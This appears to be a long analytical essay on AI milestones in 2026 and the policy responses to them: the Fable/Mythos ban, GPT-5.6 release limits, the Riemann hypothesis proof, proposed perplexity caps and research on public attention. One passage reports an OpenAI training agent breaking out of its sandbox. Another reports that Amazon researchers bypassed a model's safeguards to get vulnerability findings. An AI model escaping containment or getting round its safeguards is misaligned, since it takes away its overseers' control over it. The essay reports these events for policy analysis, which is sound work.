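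Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the ban to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the demonstration. By this account, Amazon's method bypassed a safeguard but gave no one an ability they couldn't get elsewhere.

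Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down, but it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and the government withdrew the controls. That would be surprising if the method had unlocked the full abilities of Mythos. Politics may also have played a part. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had refused officials' requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

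On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked ordinary programming work more often. The company promised to give officials early access to major new models and their safeguards, and to report serious bypasses quickly. It also began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating how serious a bypass is, based partly on how much the bypass adds to what weaker tools can already do. Agreeing on such a scale earlier might have prevented the ban.

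### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

On 25 June, after OpenAI's rival had lost a product overnight, officials asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. About 20 companies got access the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

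A source told Axios that officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the model had not reached the highest danger level for hacking. Fortune (2026) reports that in tests on two web browsers it found the beginnings of an attack but never produced a working one. Officials judged the model by comparing it with Mythos, which had alarmed them in April, because the testing system Trump had ordered did not yet exist. That comparison, rather than OpenAI's framework, determined how the company released the model.

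OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July. Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given the model a "green light", and a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted". This was formally correct, but OpenAI had held the model back at the government's request, and companies remembered what had happened to Fable.

The testing framework was due by 1 August. On 4 August, companies including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic went to Washington to review a draft, but the White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and wrote that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). There is some reason to keep the tests secret, because publishing a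 test of hacking ability would help developers train models to pass it and might help attackers. But that doesn't explain why the public should not know which companies have agreed to take part.

Anthropic and the government kept working together despite their disputes. In September the company added Fable 5.1 to its service for government agencies while its legal dispute with the Pentagon continued (FedScoop, *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*, 2026). On 6 October it replaced Project Glasswing with a three-level access programme that security professionals can apply to join. Congress does not appear to have turned any part of the June order into law by early December 2026, even after prominent researchers and company leaders called for limits on the most capable AI that autumn.

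### Reacting case by case

Leicht and Phillips-Robins, both of the Carnegie Endowment, see the episode as a warning shot that shows the need for preparation. They argue that when a new danger surprises a government that has no agreed tests or expert staff, it tends to either do nothing or crack down. If civilian agencies cannot respond, the military and intelligence agencies take over, and these are used to secrecy and central control and have little experience of regulating companies at home. The ban on Fable is good evidence for this part of the argument, since the government acted within three days of the release, did not explain itself, and backed down in less than three weeks.

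They also fear the opposite failure, which they call "governance by streetlight", where the government regulates what it happens to notice and misses whatever developers conceal. The name comes from the old joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Anthropic itself announced the dangers of Mythos, and then suffered most from the official reaction. In May the White House was blocking Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies, but it did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's nearly equal GPT-5.5. The next developer to find a dangerous ability in its tests might not disclose it.

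So far this is a prediction. After the ban, Anthropic promised officials more access, and OpenAI kept showing them its models. But both companies were preparing to sell shares and could not risk an open fight with the White House, and outsiders could test their models' hacking skills. A company could more easily hide an ability that few people know how to test for.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins regard Mythos as an easy case because the companies that control important software could repair it themselves, and a few weeks' notice may have been enough. Two of their harder cases involve steps that nobody can reverse. A letter from the Commerce Department could not recall a dangerous model if anyone could download it, as they can DeepSeek's R1. If the United States sells its advanced chips abroad and later runs short, it cannot get them back.

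Time matters most in biology. AI companies want their models to do biological research, and that skill is expected to help people design weapons, much as skill at programming led to skill at hacking. The human immune system can't be patched like software. Developing vaccines, stockpiling protective equipment, building systems to detect new diseases, and setting up checks on orders for synthetic DNA all take months or years. If a government started this work only when a dangerous model appeared, it would have to hold the model back for a long time or allow its release before the defences were ready.

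They recommended starting now, with voluntary reviews and more staff at CAISI, because they doubted that Congress would pass a major AI law in 2026. Rosen and Covino put the cost of a similar proposal at no less than $84 million a year for the centre. Phillips-Robins advised the commerce secretary under Biden, when the department set up CAISI's predecessor, so he has some attachment to the institution. His argument about lead times does not depend on which agency does the work. Even Sacks, who dismissed most such fears, conceded that the hacking risks of Mythos were "more on the real side".

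The June order does not yet reflect this argument. The NSA's classified test for whether a model counts as a covered frontier model measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not be covered.

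## The Riemann hypothesis and calls to limit AI, 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Within two weeks, executives at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had warned about losing control of AI or discussed ways to limit it. Press reports linked these statements to the proof, but Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower development ten weeks before it. The proof itself crossed none of the danger thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks, which concern weapons, hacking and automated AI research. It matters for safety mainly if AI that can prove such a theorem will soon be able to do more dangerous things, and people who follow AI closely disagree about whether it will.

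### From school problems to Millennium problems

The models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 solved problems that were written for school students and whose answers the organisers already had. Solving research problems seemed much further off. In February 2026 the mathematician Lauren Williams told Harvard (2026) that AI was "not so good at making a creative leap". She and ten colleagues were testing models on problems they had solved but not published, so that no model could have seen the answers in training.

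On 20 May OpenAI announced that a model had settled a question the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier, about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls this the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each in 2000. It asks whether a smooth flow can ever break down under the equations that describe how fluids move. Kakaes, in *Transformation*, reports that 10,000 AI agents working for OpenAI's mathematicians found a case where it does. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a rival proof, and critics accused OpenAI of bullying the two.

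On 6 October, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems. Williams counts 706 results, while Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, counts 722 manuscripts.

### What Alpöge and Claude proved

The Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers, the whole numbers above 1 that can be divided only by 1 and themselves. Primes get rarer as numbers get bigger. Near a large number *x*, about one number in ln *x* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, so near a million it is about one in 14. Adding up these chances predicts about 78,628 primes below a million. The true count is 78,498, so the prediction is off by about 130. The hypothesis limits how large this error can ever get. It implies that for every *x* from 2,657 upwards, the error is less than

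√*x* · ln *x* / 8π

which is about 550 when *x* is a million.

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann put it in terms of the zeta function, which starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extends to complex numbers, which can be plotted as points on a plane. Each point where the function equals zero adds a wave to the count of primes, and the further right the point lies, the faster its wave grows. Riemann hypothesized that all the zeros that matter lie on one vertical line. A zero to the right of that line would eventually make the error larger than the formula allows.

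Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an employee who was not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of the model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude's first 650 ideas did not work. On a second try, about 60 copies of Claude spent a day and a half on it, with little human input beyond messages such as "keep going". They showed that at least 67.2 per cent of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6 per cent. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a full proof. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported in August that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved".

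Alpöge took a more active part. By his account, reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he steered the work towards combining two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting, and then Claude "began to leave me in awe". His timeline starts with one of the results OpenAI released on 6 October and ends on 16 November. The proof therefore owed something to an expert's direction and to a rival company's published work. How much is unclear, because Anthropic's models may also have improved since August.

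### How mathematicians checked it

According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), Alpöge wrote a four-page note rather than a conventional paper. It was accompanied by source code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The code is 17 million lines long, which Williams thinks is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Claude's explanation in ordinary mathematical language is more than 250,000 pages long.

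A Lean checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. Mathematicians ran several different checkers, so a bug in one could not by itself let an error through. They also had to check that the code stated the real hypothesis and did not exploit a loophole in the software, a concern with earlier proofs of this kind, as Yates explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Checking a major proof usually takes months, but the Lean community announced its "full confidence" in this one the next day, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

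De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the proof achieved little because it has not yet given people insight, which a proof ought to do. Mathematicians may extract the ideas over the coming months, and Alpöge expects them to simplify the argument greatly. But for anyone worried about controlling AI, a proof that people cannot follow is more worrying than one they can. People can trust this result because mathematics has rules exact enough for a program, Lean, to check the proof, but most of what an AI system might do in the world cannot be checked this way.

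### How far off the forecasters were

Days before the announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus predicted a solution in 2035; in July it had predicted the 2040s. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had suggested 2050 a month earlier. Forecasters with strong records gave a 10 per cent chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. When asked, Claude put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days at 0.05 per cent.

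Mowshowitz points out that many people on Metaculus do not keep their forecasts up to date, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. Even so, nobody could have predicted 2026. The combined forecast in the 2023 survey of AI researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a problem of this kind within 27 years, but the Navier–Stokes solution came after three. Chess forecasters had done much better because they could extrapolate from decades of steadily rising ratings, while mathematicians had no comparable trend.

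Prediction markets then raised their estimate of the chance that P versus NP would be solved before 2028 from 5 per cent to above 50 within a week. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every puzzle whose answer it can quickly check. Mowshowitz, who expects rapid progress, called the jump an overreaction.

### Why people had named it as a warning sign

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is told to settle the Riemann hypothesis and converts the solar system, including the people who wanted the answer, into computing hardware. He used the example to argue that a very capable system could do terrible harm while pursuing a harmless goal. He was not predicting that proving the hypothesis would require such a system, and Claude's success does not show that Claude is one.

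Others treated a proof as a measure of ability. In 2024 Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the hypothesis, and that if one did, mathematicians' jobs would be "the least of our problems". Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote after the announcement that the problem had been the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. He compared the proof to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent. Weapons need about 90 per cent, so the uranium could not yet be used in a bomb, but the same process might enrich it further.

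The first part of Yudkowsky's argument is about selection. AI companies announce the problems their models solve and say less about the failures, so a list of successes may consist of problems that happen to suit machines. This concern doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had singled it out beforehand. The second part is that the techniques should work for any task with a definite test of success, including making AI better at building AI. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, agrees, and thinks that *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable successors that do the same in turn, may begin within months.

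One reply is that the problem must have been easier than people thought. Nate Soares, another long-standing advocate of AI safety, accepted this but said that finding much more efficient AI algorithms may also be easier than people think.

Williams raises a more serious objection, that the intelligence needed for the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. There is good reason to expect this, because Lean marks each attempt right or wrong, so a model can learn from huge numbers of attempts, as AlphaGo learned from games that it won or lost and DeepSeek's R1 learned from answers that a program could check. It would be impractical to train a model on that many real weddings.

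This objection weakens the case that Claude is close to matching people at everything, but it is less reassuring about danger. Hacking is one of the more checkable skills, since an attack on a computer either gets in or does not, and Claude Mythos had already shown how quickly that skill could improve. Much AI research is checkable too, because a developer can measure whether a new training method produces a better model. Testing whether that model has harmful aims is much harder. If progress depends on clear feedback, AI may speed up work on capabilities more than on safety. The proof is weaker evidence about biological weapons, because laboratory experiments are slow and cannot be repeated millions of times.

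### Which calls for limits came first

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September | Dario Amodei calls for slower gains in AI capability |
| September | Sam Altman asks the UN Security Council for shared standards |
| 23 September | Senator Bernie Sanders introduces a bill to ban superintelligence |
| Early November | Altman says people should always control the future |
| 20 November | Alpöge announces the proof |
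| 22 November | Meta's Alexandr Wang warns of losing control, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposes a shared measure |
| 30 November | Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits |
| 4 December | Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replies |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Puel (2026) published the full text on 12 September in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came the same month, so mathematics may have added to the general alarm, but the Riemann proof had no part in it.

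OpenAI also had a more immediate reason for concern. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that an AI agent broke out of its sandbox, the closed-off environment where OpenAI was training it, and that in September the company responded by putting work on its strongest models, both training and testing, on hold. Altman had been talking about human control since at least August, when he told a podcaster that people should "deeply control the future", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* (2026) appeared nearly four weeks before his essay with Brockman, under almost the same title.

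The clearest reaction to the proof is a warning from Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement. He also criticised colleagues in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable. In August his chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had complained that AI developers' talk was "filled with doom". The Korea Daily's *Riemann Hypothesis — Silicon Valley Sounds Alarms Over AI Superintelligence* (2026) presented the industry's warnings as following from Anthropic's breakthrough. Giella's *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (2026) did the same, but said that nobody had checked the proof, although the Lean community had checked it two days earlier.

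Pachocki's proposal came out on the same day as Wang's warning but looks much less like a reaction. It cited Amodei's September essay and contained years of confidential measurements, which OpenAI had to consider before releasing, so the company is very unlikely to have begun the work on the 20th. The event probably brought the proposal a larger audience, as Sputnik did for the education bills that followed it.

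### Perplexity as a limit

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to track and compare *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to every fragment of text that could come next. To measure perplexity, researchers give it text that it did not see in training and note the probability it assigned to each fragment that actually came next. For *n* fragments with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

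perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a text has two fragments and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The product is 1/16, so the perplexity is the square root of 16, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely fragments. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use its logarithm instead and call it *loss*.

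Pachocki treats this as a measure of intelligence because prediction is equivalent to compression, as Claude Shannon proved. A model with a perplexity of 4 could store text in two bits per fragment. To use fewer bits, it must find more of the patterns in the text.

Unlike the computing thresholds in existing laws, perplexity would reflect gains from more efficient training methods. Laboratories could agree not to go below a set perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

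However, the measure applies only to *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's own perplexity figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. A limit at GPT-4's level would hardly have slowed the company until late 2025. The leap in mathematics by DeepSeek's R1 came entirely after pretraining, so it would not have changed the underlying model's perplexity at all. Since reinforcement learning works best on problems with checkable answers, a limit on perplexity would probably do least to slow progress in the kind of skill that the Riemann proof displayed.

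In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate the size of the gap using models that anyone can download. He found that models with the same perplexity still improved over time, at about 52 per cent of the speed of the best downloadable models (range 35 to 75 per cent). On this estimate, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that this holds for the leading companies, which would put more effort into other methods if they could not improve pretraining.

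Perplexity is also difficult to compare across companies. Each company splits text into fragments differently, and longer fragments are harder to predict, so a model that uses them has higher perplexity even if it understands the text equally well. Scores also vary with the test text.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, since it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Anthropic's earlier *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These measures are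 closer to the danger Amodei and Wang describe, but outsiders would need access to a company's internal records to check them.

### Motives

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, with the limits loosening as safeguards improve. Constantin notes that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026) calls the essay a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Altman and Brockman do make one firm statement, that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

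Critics of Anthropic had made a different complaint in September. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public, while talking of a $30 trillion market. A general slowdown could help Anthropic keep its lead. Amodei's essay acknowledges that people accuse the company of hype and of seeking rules that favour it.

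These motives are real, but they do not determine whether the proposals are good. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, arguing that one company could not usefully stop while others continued. Shared limits would answer that argument if they also bound the company proposing them and someone else checked compliance. No company is neutral on a perplexity cap, because it would do the least harm to whichever company gained most from reinforcement learning.

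### What governments did

As of early December, no government appears to have changed a law or budget because of the proof. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded to Wang by asking how many more warnings Congress needed, and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But she and 40 other House members had already asked President Trump in September to lead international work on AI safety. Among the other measures Giella describes, the AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to shut down their systems in an emergency. Governor Newsom's plan for California includes a similar power over "rogue" agents. Both measures concern AI agents that get out of control, which has little to do with number theory.

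Two weeks is too short to judge the proof's effect on policy. Senate hearings on Sputnik opened 52 days after the launch, and 52 days after the proof will be 11 January 2027, when a newly elected Congress will be sitting. If Kingdon is right about policy windows, the bills with the best chance are those that already exist. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, adds a set of principles for legislation to the existing proposals. The White House had also obtained an agreement from AI companies, the White House Accords, to develop safety standards, and Altman presented perplexity as a way to carry it out.

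### Attacks on encryption

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has little direct effect on security, even though some encryption relies on prime numbers. Mathematicians had long assumed that the hypothesis was true, and codebreakers could have done the same without a proof.

AI's less famous results in cryptography matter more. Anthropic has described two attacks that Claude discovered. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand future quantum computers. Digital signatures prove who sent a message. The other is a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and the attack works only when there are fewer rounds than in normal use, so it does not expose anybody's data today. Cryptographers study shortened versions to learn how much safety margin the full cipher has.

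## What the cases share, and whether attention helped

The table compares the nine AI milestones by what was already under way, what new funding followed, whether the achievement measured what the response was about, and what lasted.

| Milestone | Already under way | New money | Did it measure what the response addressed? | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown–IBM translation, 1954 | Navy funding and university projects | Millions of dollars over a decade, only partly because of the demonstration | No. Sponsors wanted to read Soviet science, and the program translated chosen sentences | No federal projects left by late 1975 |
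| Deep Blue, 1997 | No AI proposal | None from governments | No policy response | Nothing in policy |
| Turing test, 2014 and 2025 | Disclosure laws, from other causes | None | Partly. The 2025 test measured deception, which those laws address | Nothing from the tests themselves |
| AlphaGo, 2016–2017 | South Korean AI funding and Chinese planning | At most 306 billion of South Korea's 1 trillion won | No. A board game led to industrial policy | National strategies and university programmes |
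| ChatGPT, 2022 | EU rules on general-purpose systems | £100 million in Britain, far more from investors | Partly. It showed mass use, not help with weapons | The EU's law and two testing institutes |
| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | The US policy of "AI dominance" | French and EU pledges, mostly private | Partly. It showed that China was close behind | Bans on the app and tests of Chinese models |
| Biological thresholds, 2025 | Company safety frameworks | No public money | Yes, on ambiguous evidence | Stronger safeguards, though Anthropic dropped its promise to pause |
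| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Voluntary tests and a Pentagon plan | Up to $100 million of free use from Anthropic | Yes, for hacking | The June order. The ban ended within three weeks |
| Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | Calls to slow AI development | None by early December | Mostly no. The calls were about control of AI | Too early to tell |

In every case where a government acted, part of its response had begun before the milestone. Nine famous cases cannot show what milestones do on average, and they are too few to separate causes that tend to occur together, but they can rule out some simple explanations.

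### Why some milestones moved governments

Deep Blue and AlphaGo each beat a champion at a board game and could do nothing else, so the machines' abilities do not explain why Deep Blue led to nothing and AlphaGo led to a trillion-won announcement. National pride explains some of the difference, because AlphaGo beat a South Korean hero in Seoul, whereas Deep Blue was an American machine that beat a Russian in New York. Pride explains China's plan less well, since the plan seems to have been influenced more by the White House's AI reports than by either Go match.

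An explanation based on where the machine came from fits more of the cases. Countries have usually responded to a rival's milestone by competing. The Georgetown demonstration helped start a Soviet translation programme, ChatGPT led Chinese regulators to soften a strict draft of their rules, and R1 gave American politicians an argument for spending and deregulation they already wanted. South Korea reacted to AlphaGo in a similar way, although it came from Google's London laboratory and not from a rival country. When the machine was American, Washington either did nothing, as with Deep Blue, or tried to supervise it, as with ChatGPT and Mythos. Britain and the EU responded to ChatGPT, which was also foreign to them, with tests and rules, probably because it came from an ally.

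ChatGPT's advantage over the Turing test was partly that people could try it themselves. A teacher, a police officer and a senator could each see what it meant for their own work. ChatGPT was also more of a surprise. Critics had spent decades working out why passing Turing's test would prove little, so they could rebut the 2014 announcement within days, but nobody had prepared a case against ChatGPT. By 2025, when a program passed a more careful version of the test, people were already used to machines that could hold a conversation.

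But personal use does not guarantee a broad response. R1's app also reached the top of Apple's download chart, yet the measures aimed directly at it were mostly about where users' data went.

Whether a proposal had already been drafted explains the policy response to a milestone better than pride or personal use does. No proposal was waiting when Deep Blue won, and Altman's idea of a licensing agency had no bill behind it in 2023 and was not adopted. The EU's rules, China's plan and Trump's June order all had earlier versions. Britain's AI Safety Institute is the main exception, since no one had designed it before ChatGPT. It needed only a prime minister who wanted it and a taskforce that already had a budget, which is much easier to arrange than a law. Drafts can also be adopted without any milestone, as the EU's requirement that chatbots identify themselves was.

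### How attention reaches legislators

Larger samples give a better idea of whether officials follow the public and which stories they respond to. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) uses 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. It uses keyword lists to identify messages about innovation, ethics or competition between countries.

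When the number of public tweets about AI rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, members of Congress posted 22.4 per cent more about AI that week. The effect in the other direction was only 2.4 per cent. Public interest in AI therefore seems to lead Congress rather than follow it, though the increase amounted to about one and a half extra posts a week from the whole of Congress.

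The link was about as strong for messages on innovation, at 20.2 per cent. Schiff could not distinguish the link from chance for ethics or competition. Yet over the same three years, the share of Congress's AI messages mentioning competition grew from almost nothing to about a quarter, and the share mentioning ethics grew from almost nothing to about half. In the public's tweets, the share mentioning ethics rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8 per cent. Members of Congress probably took both themes from specialists rather than the public. If so, the race narrative reached Washington without much public demand.

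The study's model leaves out events, which is an important gap for anyone interested in milestones. If AlphaGo's defeat of Ke Jie or the publication of China's plan led both groups to tweet in the same week, the result would look like public influence. Schiff warns against treating the figures as proof of causation. People who use the hashtag #AI are also likely to be more enthusiastic about the technology than the average voter.

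An experiment avoids the problem of outside events. In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, who run an AI governance lab at Purdue University, worked with a think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office one of six messages. Some messages told a story, some gave expert information, and the control only described the think tank. The stories and the expert information each came in two versions, one about economic and technological competition and one about ethics. Schiff and Schiff then counted who clicked on the links or signed up for a webinar.

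*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports that expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over the control message and stories raised it by 34 per cent, so stories did at least as well. Messages about ethics did as well as messages about competition. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

A milestone gives advocates a ready-made story, and the experiment suggests that such stories get legislators' attention even on a technical subject. It also suggests that legislators are not naturally more interested in beating China than in preventing harm. If talk of competition dominates after a milestone, the people telling the story are a more likely reason than the legislators hearing it. But clicking a link takes almost no effort, and the experiment took place a year before ChatGPT, when many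 offices knew little about AI. Legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws were the most responsive, so the same emails might get less response today.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

After the open letters of 2023, some critics argued that attention was going to the wrong dangers. In an editorial, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article on how the public assesses risks, discusses the editorial at length.

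Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

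The catastrophe headlines raised people's estimate of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which people in every group thought more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

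This is good evidence that individuals can worry about two things at once. But governments and newspapers have to choose, because ministers' time, front pages and budgets are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on treating AI as human, makes this point and concludes that the effect on funding and regulators' attention is still an open question.

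The evidence is mixed. A House of Lords committee had once proposed a summit on AI ethics, but Britain's 2023 summit dealt with the most advanced models instead, so attention to those models seems to have displaced ethics. But Biden's order covered discrimination and privacy as well as extreme risks, the EU kept its strict requirements for uses such as sorting job applications, and American states have produced many bills on chatbots and children.

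News coverage of AI also did not focus mainly on catastrophe. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Broad social risks ranked first of six categories, while existential risks ranked fifth, ahead of only environmental risks.

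Some critics add that talk of extinction advertises AI and so attracts investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. The dates support this, since Microsoft was negotiating its investment in OpenAI before either open letter was published.

### Benchmarks and a narrower field

Milestones also influence what researchers work on. Benchmarks do this all the time on a smaller scale, because each record score is a minor milestone within the field. Some benchmarks now have a wider audience. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that chief executives tell shareholders how their models scored on one test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions.

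*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the practice of scoring systems on a shared set of examples to American funders who had lost patience with open-ended AI research in the 1980s. They wanted measurable progress on tasks they cared about, and the scores gave them that. Like ALPAC with translation, they judged research by its practical results, but they built the measurement in from the start instead of waiting for a review.

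The field then made its fastest progress. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a contest to identify the objects in photographs, with far fewer errors than any competing method. Its design was nearly the same as that of a 1989 network, but it had 60 million adjustable numbers instead of 10,000, and its developers trained it on graphics cards made for video games. From 2013, papers on neural networks multiplied, while research on the main alternatives stayed level even as the field grew rapidly. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture. Researchers who need a record score to get published do best by slightly improving the current record holder.

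Chess programmers had made the same choice in the 1970s, when selective programs kept losing tournaments to faster ones. But computer chess was a small field, whereas the switch to neural networks changed most of AI.

Several studies have tried to measure the narrowing. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) examined which test datasets researchers used in 26,691 papers. It measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if researchers on a task use all the available datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. The coefficient rose by an estimated 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, to a median of 0.60, and a few elite institutions had created most of the dominant datasets. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) found that the variety of topics in AI preprints had stopped growing while the number of papers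 grew rapidly. Companies' research covered a narrower range of topics than universities' but had more influence.

Computer science papers were already growing more alike before ChatGPT. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the vocabulary of pairs of papers from a collection of 2.5 million published between 2015 and 2025. Similarity among computer science papers rose at a nearly constant rate, slowing slightly after 2021. It hardly changed in mathematics and physics.

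ChatGPT probably helped determine which topic researchers converged on. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted topics in 80,814 papers at five leading conferences. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". The number was 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, and the share of all papers rose from under 4 per cent to about 19. Khanbayov and Kurban do not claim to know the cause. Reinforcement learning, the subject AlphaGo made famous, grew steadily without such a jump, but their data begin in 2017 and would miss a jump in 2016, the year of the Seoul match.

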